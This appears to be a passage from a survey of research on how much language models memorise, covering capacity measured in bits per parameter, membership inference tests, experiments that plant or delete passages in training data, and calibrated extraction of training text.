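In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise privacy methods for treating valid but unusual records the same as noise, and so discarding both. They want training methods that can distinguish the two. Feldman's argument shows why this is difficult, since a learner that has seen a subgroup once can't tell from that record alone whether the subgroup will matter again.

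A learner may have other clues, however. A company could recognise phone numbers in private emails by their format and mask them before training without much effect on accuracy, because few future texts will contain those numbers. A sentence about someone's illness is harder to filter out because it looks like any other rare fact, and a rule broad enough to catch every such sentence would also remove many facts that the model needs.

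## How much a network can store

The number of rare records a network keeps depends partly on how many bits its weights can hold. Morris and colleagues measured this limit by training small GPT-style networks on random text, where memorising is the only way to predict better.

### Filling a network with random text

Each training sequence was a row of 64 random tokens from a list of 2,048. One such token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries exactly 704. As with the random phone numbers, a network that did not train on a sequence can't shorten it, and needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it. If training shortens the code to 100 bits, the weights must hold 604 bits about that sequence. For a dataset of n sequences:

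memorised bits = 704n − total code length under the trained network

Morris and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on larger and larger datasets. Each network memorised small datasets almost completely, but as the datasets grew, the amount it memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with a million parameters can hold about 3.6 million bits. It could memorise all of 1,000 sequences of 704 bits each. If it trained on 20,000 such sequences, it could hold an average of only about 180 bits of each.

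Doubling the computer memory used for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, a gain of 9%. At either precision, most of that memory holds nothing that this method can detect.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a 2.2-million-parameter network that they had first trained on Wikipedia text. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps of training on random sequences, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The figure was still rising by then, but only by a few per cent with each doubling of training time. As a check, they scored 1,024 random sequences that were not in the training data and found less than 0.25 memorised bits in each. The measurement method clearly works, but 3.6 bits is only what long ordinary training achieved, and a better training method might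 store more.

### Why other estimates are lower

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier measured about 2 bits per parameter using facts instead of random tokens. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and wrote these details into short English biographies. Each person's details carry 47.6 bits and the name adds a few more, so a million people come to about 55 million bits, which a network with about 30 million parameters could learn almost perfectly. In the main experiments, no network stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 left this capacity almost unchanged, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

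Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the bits in the facts, although their networks also used capacity to learn how the sentences were worded. This does not seem to explain the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits, because Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) got much the same result as Allen-Zhu and Li without using sentences, in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. Their networks learned random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France", with a single token for each part. The researchers searched for the smallest network that could get every fact right, and on their six largest datasets it held 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

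The lowest figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), where networks had to learn random answers to random four-token questions.

| Study | What the networks learned | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5–3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.0–4.0, rising with training time |
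| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts without sentences | 2.0–2.2 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | 0.8 |

Part of the spread in estimates comes from training time. Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. The standard of success also differs, as Basareh and colleagues required every fact to be right, whereas the random-text method includes records that a network has only partly stored.

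Song and Ye used tiny networks, of about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and two training techniques that discourage memorising. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and dropout switches off a random fifth of certain signals inside the network. These settings probably account for much of the low figure, but nobody has tested this by changing them one at a time.

Basareh and colleagues also dispute the idea that capacity grows in proportion to size, but their results support it. When they counted every parameter, the amount stored levelled off at around 2 bits per parameter. Their objection rests on the parameters outside the embedding table, the part of a network that holds a row of numbers for each token. The number of these parameters grew far more slowly than the number of facts. But most of the information must have been in the table, which made up 99% of the network.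 The largest dataset contained 49,920 facts of about 14 bits each, or about 700,000 bits, and the network that learned it had only 4,617 parameters outside the table. To store all the facts, each of those would have had to hold about 150 bits, several times more than the computer memory it occupies.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the leading estimates of storage capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It uses the link between a model's size and its factual knowledge to estimate how many parameters closed models have.

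### What fits into 3.6 gigabytes

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues use as an example can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its 7 terabytes of training text take up nearly 2,000 times as much. Even if the model could compress that text to 8.3% of its original size, as Chinchilla did with Wikipedia, the result would take up about 580 gigabytes, or 160 times the model's capacity. The model therefore cannot store everything it trained on, even if the true figure is 2 or 4 bits per parameter.

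The earlier estimate was that passages occurring only once account for less than 3% of what such a model might save compared with LZMA2. The lower capacity reduces that limit to about 0.6%.

But 3.6 gigabytes is enough for a lot of selected text. A novel of 100,000 words takes up about 600 kilobytes. If a model's knowledge of English lets it encode novels at a tenth of their size, it has room for 60,000 of them. The same space would hold about 870 million random ten-digit phone numbers. Either would leave no space for grammar or arithmetic, but even 1% of the capacity would hold 600 novels, so the calculation can't show whether a particular song or phone number is in the weights. It also relies on a rate that Morris and colleagues measured with random text on networks hundreds of times smaller.

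How much a network stores about particular facts depends partly on the rest of its training data. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven out of every eight training tokens came from junk text. The network stored only a twentieth as much about the useful facts as it did without the junk, although each fact still appeared 100 times. When a special token marked the useful text, much as a web address might, the network stored half as much as it did without the junk. With 1,000 appearances per fact, the junk had little effect even without the marker.

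When fine-tuning a model, engineers often leave its weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, which they can share as a separate file. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on their small network held between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. A typical adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter it could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, of private data.

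Ordinary fine-tuning may use very little of this capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit addition problems. At 2 bits per parameter, it could have held 4.4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems. The underlying model could already add fairly well, so there was little left to memorise.

In a second experiment, they planted random codes that the model could not work out. Fine-tuning on the right answers stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% in the eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none. It rewards only answers the model itself produces, and the model rarely guessed a two-digit code and never guessed an eight-digit one.

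### Measuring memorisation in ordinary text

With random tokens, the true entropy of the data is known exactly. For ordinary text nobody knows it, so Morris and colleagues use a second model, the reference model, to represent general knowledge of the source. They define the unintended memorisation of a text x as

K(x | reference model) − K(x | reference model and trained model)

K is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general, so they estimate it from the code lengths that the two models give. Someone with both models can choose whichever code is shorter, so the estimate becomes

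max(0, log₂ p_trained(x) − log₂ p_reference(x))

If the reference model needs 300 bits to encode a French sentence and the trained model needs 250, the trained model has 50 bits of unintended memorisation about the sentence. If the trained model needed 320 bits, its unintended memorisation would be zero.

The choice of reference model can change this score considerably. One that predicts French poorly might need 400 bits for the same sentence, which would raise the score to 150, although 100 of those bits would reflect the trained model's better prediction of French in general. A very good reference model lowers the score. If the trained model has stored 20 bits about the sentence but would otherwise need 40 more bits than the reference model to encode it, its code is 20 bits longer and the score is zero. A reference model that was trained on the sentence may also have memorised it, which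 would hide the trained model's memorisation.

Morris and colleagues compared their small networks with an "oracle", a larger model trained on much more text. The comparison largely avoids counting knowledge of English as memorisation, but it can miss records that a small network has partly stored. The texts with the highest memorisation scores tended to contain rare words, which is consistent with the proofs that an accurate learner has to keep rare records.

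### When the data outgrow the network

As Morris and colleagues trained networks on increasing amounts of real text, unintended memorisation rose and then fell. It began to fall roughly when the dataset contained more information than the network could hold, and from that point the loss on new text began to improve. Part of the fall in memorisation may come from the comparison with the oracle, since a small network trained on varied text predicts most of it less well than a large one. The improvement on new text doesn't depend on the oracle, and it shows that the networks had begun to generalise.

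This pattern is an example of double descent. A network's error on new data often falls at first as the network or its dataset grows, rises to a peak when the network can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. In these experiments the second fall began when the data exceeded the capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that once a network can no longer store each record separately, it has to reuse the same information for many records. Information that applies to many records also helps with new ones.

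The 2025 version of their paper says that "grokking" begins at this point. The term usually means that a network fits its training data early in a training run and learns to handle new data only much later in the same run. It was a confusing choice here, because the experiments compared separate networks trained on different amounts of data. The abstract of the 2026 ICML version, *How much can language models memorize?*, leaves the word out.

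Song and Ye studied grokking and found that networks with plenty of spare capacity may still generalise straight away. Their task was division modulo a prime number p, where numbers start again from 0 after p − 1, as hours do on a clock. If p is 7, then 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 times 2 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The networks trained on half of all possible problems and were tested on the other half. For p = 113, the training half contains 6,328 problems, and a list of their answers takes about 43,000 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network would need about 55,000 parameters to memorise that list.

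For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that solved nearly all the problems in both halves were slightly smaller than this, so they had probably learned something more compact than a list of answers. Somewhat larger networks could have stored the whole list, but they did as well on new problems as on old ones from the start. Only networks above a certain size consistently memorised the answers first and learned to divide later.

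Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. They timed how long networks of each size took to memorise random answers with the same information content, and how long they took to learn division. Memorising took far longer when the data filled more of a network's capacity. If f is the share of the capacity that the data fill, the number of passes over the data was roughly

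12.07 × e^(11.1f)

A network needed about 37 passes through the data to memorise enough to fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 to fill half. A given dataset fills less of a larger network's capacity, so larger networks memorise it much faster, and large enough networks memorise it before they learn the rule.

Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which consistent grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), but it was typically about 48% larger. The same measurements led to the prediction that no network of any size would consistently show grokking for primes above about 168. Cases still appeared at 173, 181 and 191, but none appeared at 193, 197 or 199.

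In these experiments, networks trained on text began to generalise when they ran out of capacity, but many trained on division generalised with capacity to spare. The data may explain the difference. One short rule solves every division problem, so a network that has learned it gains nothing by also storing the answers. No rule predicts everything in a real text, so a network with spare capacity can still lower its training loss by memorising names and numbers. The strong weight decay that Song and Ye used may also have favoured the rule.

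Basareh and colleagues tested more directly whether derivable facts take up less room. Some of their datasets contained facts that followed from others. For instance, if Anna is Ben's sibling, then Ben is Anna's, and someone's mother's parent is their grandparent. With 360 or more facts, a smaller network could store such a dataset than could store the same number of unrelated facts, but only after a thorough search for the best training settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the related facts needed networks just as large as the unrelated ones. A network may therefore store a derivable fact as if it were independent, even when a more compact solution exists.

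### Guessing whether a record was in the training data

A membership test uses a model's output to guess whether a certain record was in its training data. The simplest version classifies a record as training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. Morris and colleagues found that the test's success depends on the ratio of the model's capacity to the size of its dataset. As the dataset grows, success falls along an S-shaped curve until the test is no better than chance. They fitted the curve to small networks, and it roughly predicted the results for networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For today's heavily trained language models, the curve predicts that the test will fail on an average record.

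The 8-billion-parameter model has a capacity of 28.8 billion bits. If it used all of this for memorising, spread evenly over its 15 trillion training tokens, each token would get about 0.002 bits and a 1,000-token document about 2 bits. The code lengths of such documents can easily differ by hundreds of bits because of their subject and style, so a saving of 2 bits is impossible to notice.

A stronger test can remove much of that variation. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained 128 extra models on random halves of a text collection, so that for any document, some models had trained on it and others hadn't. They compared the target model's loss on the document with the losses of both groups, which accounts for how predictable the document is.

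Hayes and colleagues tried this on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained for one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter. They scored the test by how often it ranked a random training document above a random one the model hadn't seen, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. In a separate comparison, training a model for two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

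Even the strong test was therefore only moderately successful, and the conditions favoured it. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, over 90 times as many as these models, so its weights would hold much less information about an average document. The test would also require training 128 models of that size, which few outsiders could afford. But memorisation is uneven, and a document that contains a rare name or appears many times can take up much more than 2 bits. A membership test may still detect such a document even if it fails on almost all others.

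## Experiments that add or delete passages in the training data

A membership test works on a finished model, so the tester has to estimate how the model would have turned out without a given document. Researchers who control the training data can measure the difference directly by training one model with a passage and another without it, while keeping everything else the same.

### What finished models can't show

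When a released model completes a sentence from a novel word for word, it may have memorised the sentence or predicted it without having memorised it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hubble* that studies of finished models can rarely separate these two explanations.

Comparing older and newer documents causes a similar problem, because they differ in topic and style. Many evaluations of membership tests make this comparison, treating texts from before a model's cut-off date as training data and later texts as unseen. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which simple classifiers that never consulted the model beat published membership tests on several such benchmarks. Flipping a coin to decide which of two similar passages goes into the training data avoids this problem, because apart from training, only chance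 can then make the inserted passages easier to predict than the others.

These experiments need a lot of computing. The Hubble project used about 200,000 hours on A100 chips. Researchers therefore tend to combine many experiments in a single training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten at once by changing 1.8% of a model's training data, and replicated five earlier results. Combining experiments could distort the results if one inserted text affected how well the model remembered another. Wei and colleagues checked for this by training three extra models, each with only one category of inserted text, and got matching results.

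### Planting passages up to 256 times

Wei and colleagues trained the main Hubble models, which have 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each of the four combinations, they trained a standard model and one whose data also contained planted texts. These included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, chat logs and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Beforehand, they deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted texts, so that the copy counts would be accurate. The copies together made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

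The table shows how well a simple membership test based on the model's loss distinguished planted texts from similar texts that the model had never seen. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. All four columns are for models trained on 500 billion tokens. The book passages come from little-read books.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
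|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one copy, the test barely worked. The standard 8-billion-parameter model, which had seen none of the book passages, scored 0.52 on the same comparison, so most of the apparent success at one copy is chance. With 64 copies, the test was almost perfect on the larger model. The larger model's score for book passages with 16 copies was the same as the smaller model's with 64.

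The number of copies at which memorisation appears depends on how one measures memorisation. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage lowered the model's loss on that passage by a statistically significant amount. But the model only began to reproduce such passages word for word from a 50-token prompt when they had occurred 16 times.

How much the models recalled from the biographies depended heavily on the prompt. Each biography included details such as a birthplace, a university, an email address and a long random identifier. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, that same model supplied a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did much worse if it contained only the name. The Hubble models could write out the random identifier when given the preceding text, and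 could pick it from a list, but couldn't produce it from the name alone. A failed prompt therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing from the weights.

Researchers can plant test questions in the training data to distinguish memorising an answer from learning how to find it. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, planting a single copy of each question raised accuracy on the planted questions in three of the test sets. The models improved little or not at all on other questions from the same tests. One test, WinoGrande, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, and Wei and colleagues planted only one sentence from each pair. The models then did worse on the other sentence than on completely new ones, presumably because they repeated the answer they had memorised.

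### Dilution and timing

The training sets of 100 and 500 billion tokens contained the same planted texts, with the same number of copies of each. A text with 256 copies therefore appeared about once every 0.4 billion tokens in the smaller set and once every 2 billion in the larger one. On nearly every test, the model trained on more data had memorised the planted texts less well. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it as a way to reduce memorisation.

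Dilution has limits, though. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised texts with 64 or more copies clearly enough for near-perfect detection, even after 500 billion tokens. In practice, a company that collects five times as much web text will also collect more copies of popular songs and news stories, so dilution should work best for text that occurs in only a few places, such as a private email that someone once posted online.

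Forgetting is a likely reason for dilution. Wei and colleagues tested this by training six more 1-billion-parameter models, with all the copies placed in one half or one quarter of the training run. The model given the copies only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while the one given them only in the last quarter had memorised more than a model given them throughout. During training, memorisation rose while copies were still appearing and then declined, even for texts with 256 copies. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found substantial forgetting of planted test questions. In their finished model, four copies of a question raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

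Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should put sensitive data early in training. This only helps if no copies appear later. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Pythia, a family of openly published models, much of the memorisation happens very early in training, before the models have learned basic general patterns. Its analysis suggests that repeated exposure helps the models retain what they memorised early.

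### What a single exposure leaves behind

Most private records occur only once or a few times, and the Hubble tests found little at such low counts. Banaei and colleagues used a more sensitive comparison, based on OLMo 2, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI has published along with its training data and the exact order in which the data were used. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for the 1-billion-parameter version, replacing about 0.14% of the text with new documents. The institute's own model was otherwise trained on the same data in the same order, so it shows how the model would have turned out without the new documents.

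The new documents came from 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into training. The main analysis used 4,832 pairs in which one document appeared exactly once in training and neither had appeared in earlier training data.

Training on a document once shortened its code by an average of 0.032 bits per token compared with its partner, or about 32 bits for a document of 1,000 tokens. The inserted document's code shortened more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is real, but it rarely identifies a particular document. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones, or 8.8% after adjusting for the noise in each document's score. Averaging across documents worked much better, and 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection about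 80% of the time.

The trace also grew in proportion to the number of copies. For research papers from arXiv, an online archive, it rose from 0.033 bits per token with one copy to 1.05 bits with 32. The test detected about 6% of papers with one copy, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These rates are rough because each group of repeated papers contained only about 100 pairs.

These results complicate the advice to put sensitive data early. Documents from the first sixth of this training stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end, while those from the last sixth had lost about 18%. But training takes larger steps at the beginning of the stage, so the early documents' peak effect was about four times as large. The two differences almost cancelled out, and early and late documents were about equally detectable in the finished model. In Hubble, forgetting clearly outweighed any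 such difference in peak effect. How much early placement helps therefore depends on how quickly the developer reduces the step size.

Further training to turn OLMo 2 into a chatbot did not remove the traces either. About 89% of the average effect remained after the institute's full procedure, which includes reinforcement learning.

A small change in probability does not mean that someone can recover the passage. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for recoverable passages among complex sequences that a model had been trained on only once. They counted a sequence as complex if an ordinary file compressor couldn't shrink it below 80% of its original size. They gave saved versions of two models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, the first 32 tokens of each sequence and counted how many edits would turn the output into the true next 64 tokens.

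Most sequences were never memorised, but some seemed to be missing from one saved version of a model and then reappeared in a later one, although the model had not been trained on them again. Duan and colleagues suspected that these sequences had been in the weights all along. They tested this by adding a little random noise to all the weights of the earlier version, repeating this 200 times, and keeping the output closest to the original text. This recovered many of the sequences that later reappeared, whereas sampling 200 different answers from the unchanged model did not. Adding noise failed on sequences that never reappeared and on sequences that the model had not yet been trained on.

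This is suggestive, but the experiment did not change the training data, so it can't rule out other sources for the text. Duan and colleagues counted a sequence as repeated only if 30 or more tokens in a row matched, so they could have missed near-copies. Two of their published examples look like boilerplate, one from an automated message in a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system and the other from a website disclaimer. The comparison with unseen sequences is also not quite fair, because the researchers chose the "latent" sequences knowing that the model eventually produced them, but did not choose the unseen ones that way. Someone without the original text would also have trouble telling which of the 200 outputs was right.

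*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It examines rare sequences that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce, and identifies four types that only appear to be memorised after one exposure. According to *Position* (2026), such cases are often reconstructions of templates or common patterns. The 2024 paper also tested this directly, by inserting new sequences once and continuing to train. It concludes that models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary sequence word for word from one exposure, at the batch size used in Pythia's pretraining. (The batch size is the number of sequences that contribute to each adjustment of the weights, so a larger batch weakens the influence of each one.)

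A single exposure to a passage therefore leaves information in the weights, but these experiments give little reason to expect that the passage can usually be recovered. Most of the experiments used fairly small models, and the Hubble results suggest that larger models memorise a passage after fewer exposures.

### Deleting passages and training again

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, found passages it could complete, deleted those passages from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. If models stored passages as separate records, the new model should have been unable to complete the deleted ones.

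The training set contained 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, and the models had between about 300 million and 2.8 billion parameters. For each document, Liu and colleagues gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters passed this test for 151,598 passages.

Exact filtering deleted a 50-token stretch of training text only if all of it matched one of these passages. Stricter filters deleted any such stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of them. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model on each filtered dataset. The table gives the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

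| Shared run that led to deletion | Training text deleted | Passages the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

After exact filtering, the new model still completed about 61,000 of the passages. Models of other sizes gave similar results, with completion rates of 40% to 48% after exact filtering and 1.0% to 1.8% after the strictest filtering. Bordt and Pawelczyk later repeated the experiment in their combined training run, and their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having seen them word for word.

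Near-duplicates explain much of the memorisation that remained after exact filtering. One of the memorised passages was from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and the training data also contained versions with different capital letters or a few words left out. An exact filter misses a copy if even one token differs, but the model can still learn the standard wording from many slightly different copies.

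Other passages came from templates and shared short fragments with other pages. A genealogy website used the same questions about family origins and coats of arms on every page and changed only the surname. Deleting the page about one Irish family left hundreds of tokens of the same template on pages about other families. The new model could learn the template from those pages and copy the surname from the prompt.

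Stricter filters removed most of these, and the surviving passages increasingly followed derivable patterns, which a model can continue without having seen the passage, such as the ten times table, the alphabet, lists of consecutive dates and numbered headings. Liu and colleagues also gave the surviving passages to models trained on other data. The stricter the filter, the larger the share of passages those models could complete. The researchers found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented an unusual passage.

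The 40% figure is a share of the passages that the original model could already complete, not of all deleted text. Liu and colleagues tested only the beginnings of documents, where web pages tend to have standard headings and templates. A model would probably be less likely to complete a passage from the middle of a novel after that passage was deleted from its training data. Searching for near-duplicates took so much computation that the researchers did it for only a few randomly chosen passages, but they found near-duplicates of every one.

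### Which overlaps count as the same record

Liu and colleagues showed that a model can learn to reproduce a passage from a dataset that contains no substantial run of it. They took texts of about 250 tokens, such as a recent news article, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one experiment, they replaced about every second token with a random one, at different positions in each version. No version was readable, and a search for shared runs of even a dozen tokens would have found almost nothing to delete. But the right token for each position still appeared in about half of the versions, while the random replacements varied. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 500 million parameters could complete the original word for word.

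Several altered copies of a passage can contribute more to memorisation than one exact copy. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) compares training on exact copies with training on altered ones. A membership test scored 0.90 after training on ten exact copies, 0.87 when four tokens differed in the altered copies, and 0.68 when about a third of the tokens differed. With a single exact copy, the score was 0.59.

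Wei and colleagues ran into the same problem by accident. Many questions in ELLie, one of their planted test sets, began with the same sentence and differed only afterwards. The random draw put some of these questions into the training data and left out others that shared their opening. The models then answered more than half of the left-out questions correctly, while the standard models got almost none right. The researchers had checked for duplicates, but they hadn't counted a shared first sentence as duplication. As a result, they couldn't use ELLie to measure dilution.

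Documents can also contain the information in a record without sharing any long run of words with it. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. When the prompt gave every detail but one, this model picked the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt gave only the name, the model trained on paraphrases did better, at least for the most repeated texts. A filter based on shared wording would miss most of these paraphrases, although each contains all the personal details.

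Even unrelated documents on similar subjects have some influence. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on other arXiv papers made arXiv papers that were never inserted easier for the model to predict by about 0.061 bits per token, nearly twice the extra effect of inserting a particular paper. This gain comes mostly from general knowledge of how such papers look, and few people would say that it makes an unseen paper part of the training data. But it can cause false positives in a careless test. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen posts from a question-and-answer website, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

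A request to delete a record therefore has to specify whether it covers altered copies, quotations, paraphrases and pages from the same template. A narrow definition leaves most of the relevant copies in place, while a broad one can destroy useful data. The five-token filter did this when it removed almost a third of the training text to deal with passages that made up 0.05% of it. The right definition depends on the information. Searching for the digits in every common format would find nearly all copies of a random phone number, but searching for shared wording may not be enough for a famous quotation, however broad the search.

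Unlearning usually aims to match a model retrained without the chosen data. Liu and colleagues built such retrained models, and some still produced the deleted passages. A company that retrains without a document can truthfully say that it no longer uses that document, but it can't promise that the model will never produce the same text.

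## Extracting training text from released models

Few people outside the company that built a model can retrain it to find out what one document contributed. A novelist who suspects that a model has memorised their book can examine only the finished model, and often only its outputs. Researchers in this position rely on extraction, which means trying to get the model to output passages from its training data.

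Nicholas Carlini and co-authors did much of the early work. In 2021 they found licences, code and personal details from the training data in text generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023 they showed that models repeat more training text when they are larger, when the text occurs more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer. The Hubble experiments later confirmed the effects of size and repetition using passages planted in the training data.

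### The standard test and its probabilistic version

In the usual test, the tester prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a known 100-token passage from its training text and counts the passage as extracted if the model outputs the other 50 exactly. Most studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token, so a passage either passes or fails. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as the field's minimum for a valid claim of extraction.

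Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, can miss a passage that the model has stored almost perfectly. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.99 each, but gives the other one only 0.4 and a wrong token 0.6. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token and so doesn't reproduce the passage, but random sampling would reproduce it exactly about once in four attempts.

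Probabilistic extraction avoids this problem by calculating the probability of the whole continuation. If c is the prompt and s₁ to s₅₀ are the right tokens, then

P = P(s₁ | c) × P(s₂ | c, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | c, s₁, …, s₄₉)

The tester already has the passage, so the model can compute the probabilities of all 50 tokens in one pass, without generating anything. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for the whole passage corresponds to a code length of about 70 bits, or 1.4 bits per token. The chance that a passage with probability P appears at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

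In practice, a prompt often contains other text before the training passage. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, scored 50,000 web passages on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with and without a document in front of the prefix. They counted a passage as extractable if the model gave 32 tokens of it a probability of at least about one in nine million. Adding a document lowered the total number of extractable passages, but some passages became extractable only with the document. Passages far above the threshold almost always stayed extractable, while those near it could become extractable or stop being so. Predictable website boilerplate might also reach this threshold, even if the model had not memorised it.

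### Matches that don't show memorisation

A model can output a training passage without having memorised it. As an extreme example, Cooper and colleagues asked the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages given in the prompt. It exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had never seen. Anyone who tested only the training passages could have reported that the model had memorised 70% of them.

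The same mistake can occur in serious research. One published method searches for a prompt, usually gibberish, that makes the model output a chosen text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several of its words, which the method allows.

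Short matches are another source of error. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper criticises its measure, which counted every run of five or more words that an output shared with the book, when the outputs together could be about 100 times as long as the book. If one output contained a phrase like "two cups on the table", the measure would count every place where the book uses that phrase. The paper also reported matches of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction.

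The length of a match is only a rough guide to whether the model memorised the text. A 50-token minimum would exclude a random phone number, which no model could guess, but accept a long list of consecutive dates, which a model can continue without having seen it. To interpret a match, we need to know how probable the text would be for a model that hadn't trained on it.

### Calibrating against text the model cannot have seen

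Cooper and colleagues estimate this with a matched comparison. The tester collects N passages that resemble the suspected training passage in source, format and length, but that the model can't have seen, usually because someone wrote them after its training. These passages are the controls. The tester scores them and the suspected passage in exactly the same way and calculates

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspected passage) / (N + 1)

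The tester claims memorisation only if p is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, the suspected passage has to score higher than the fifth-highest control.

This test needs no theory of how the model stores text. A suspected passage that the model had not seen would be like one more control, equally likely to take any rank among the 5,001, so its chance of ranking in the top five would be 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. The test also accounts for requests to repeat a text, because anything that raises the scores of unseen text raises the threshold too. A passage that fails the test may still be in the weights.

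Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, all of which were in the training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long.

| | 10-token continuations | 50-token continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
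| False-positive rate, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| False positives as a share of apparent extractions | 24% | 5% |
| Memorised according to the probabilistic test | 1.06% | 2.64% |

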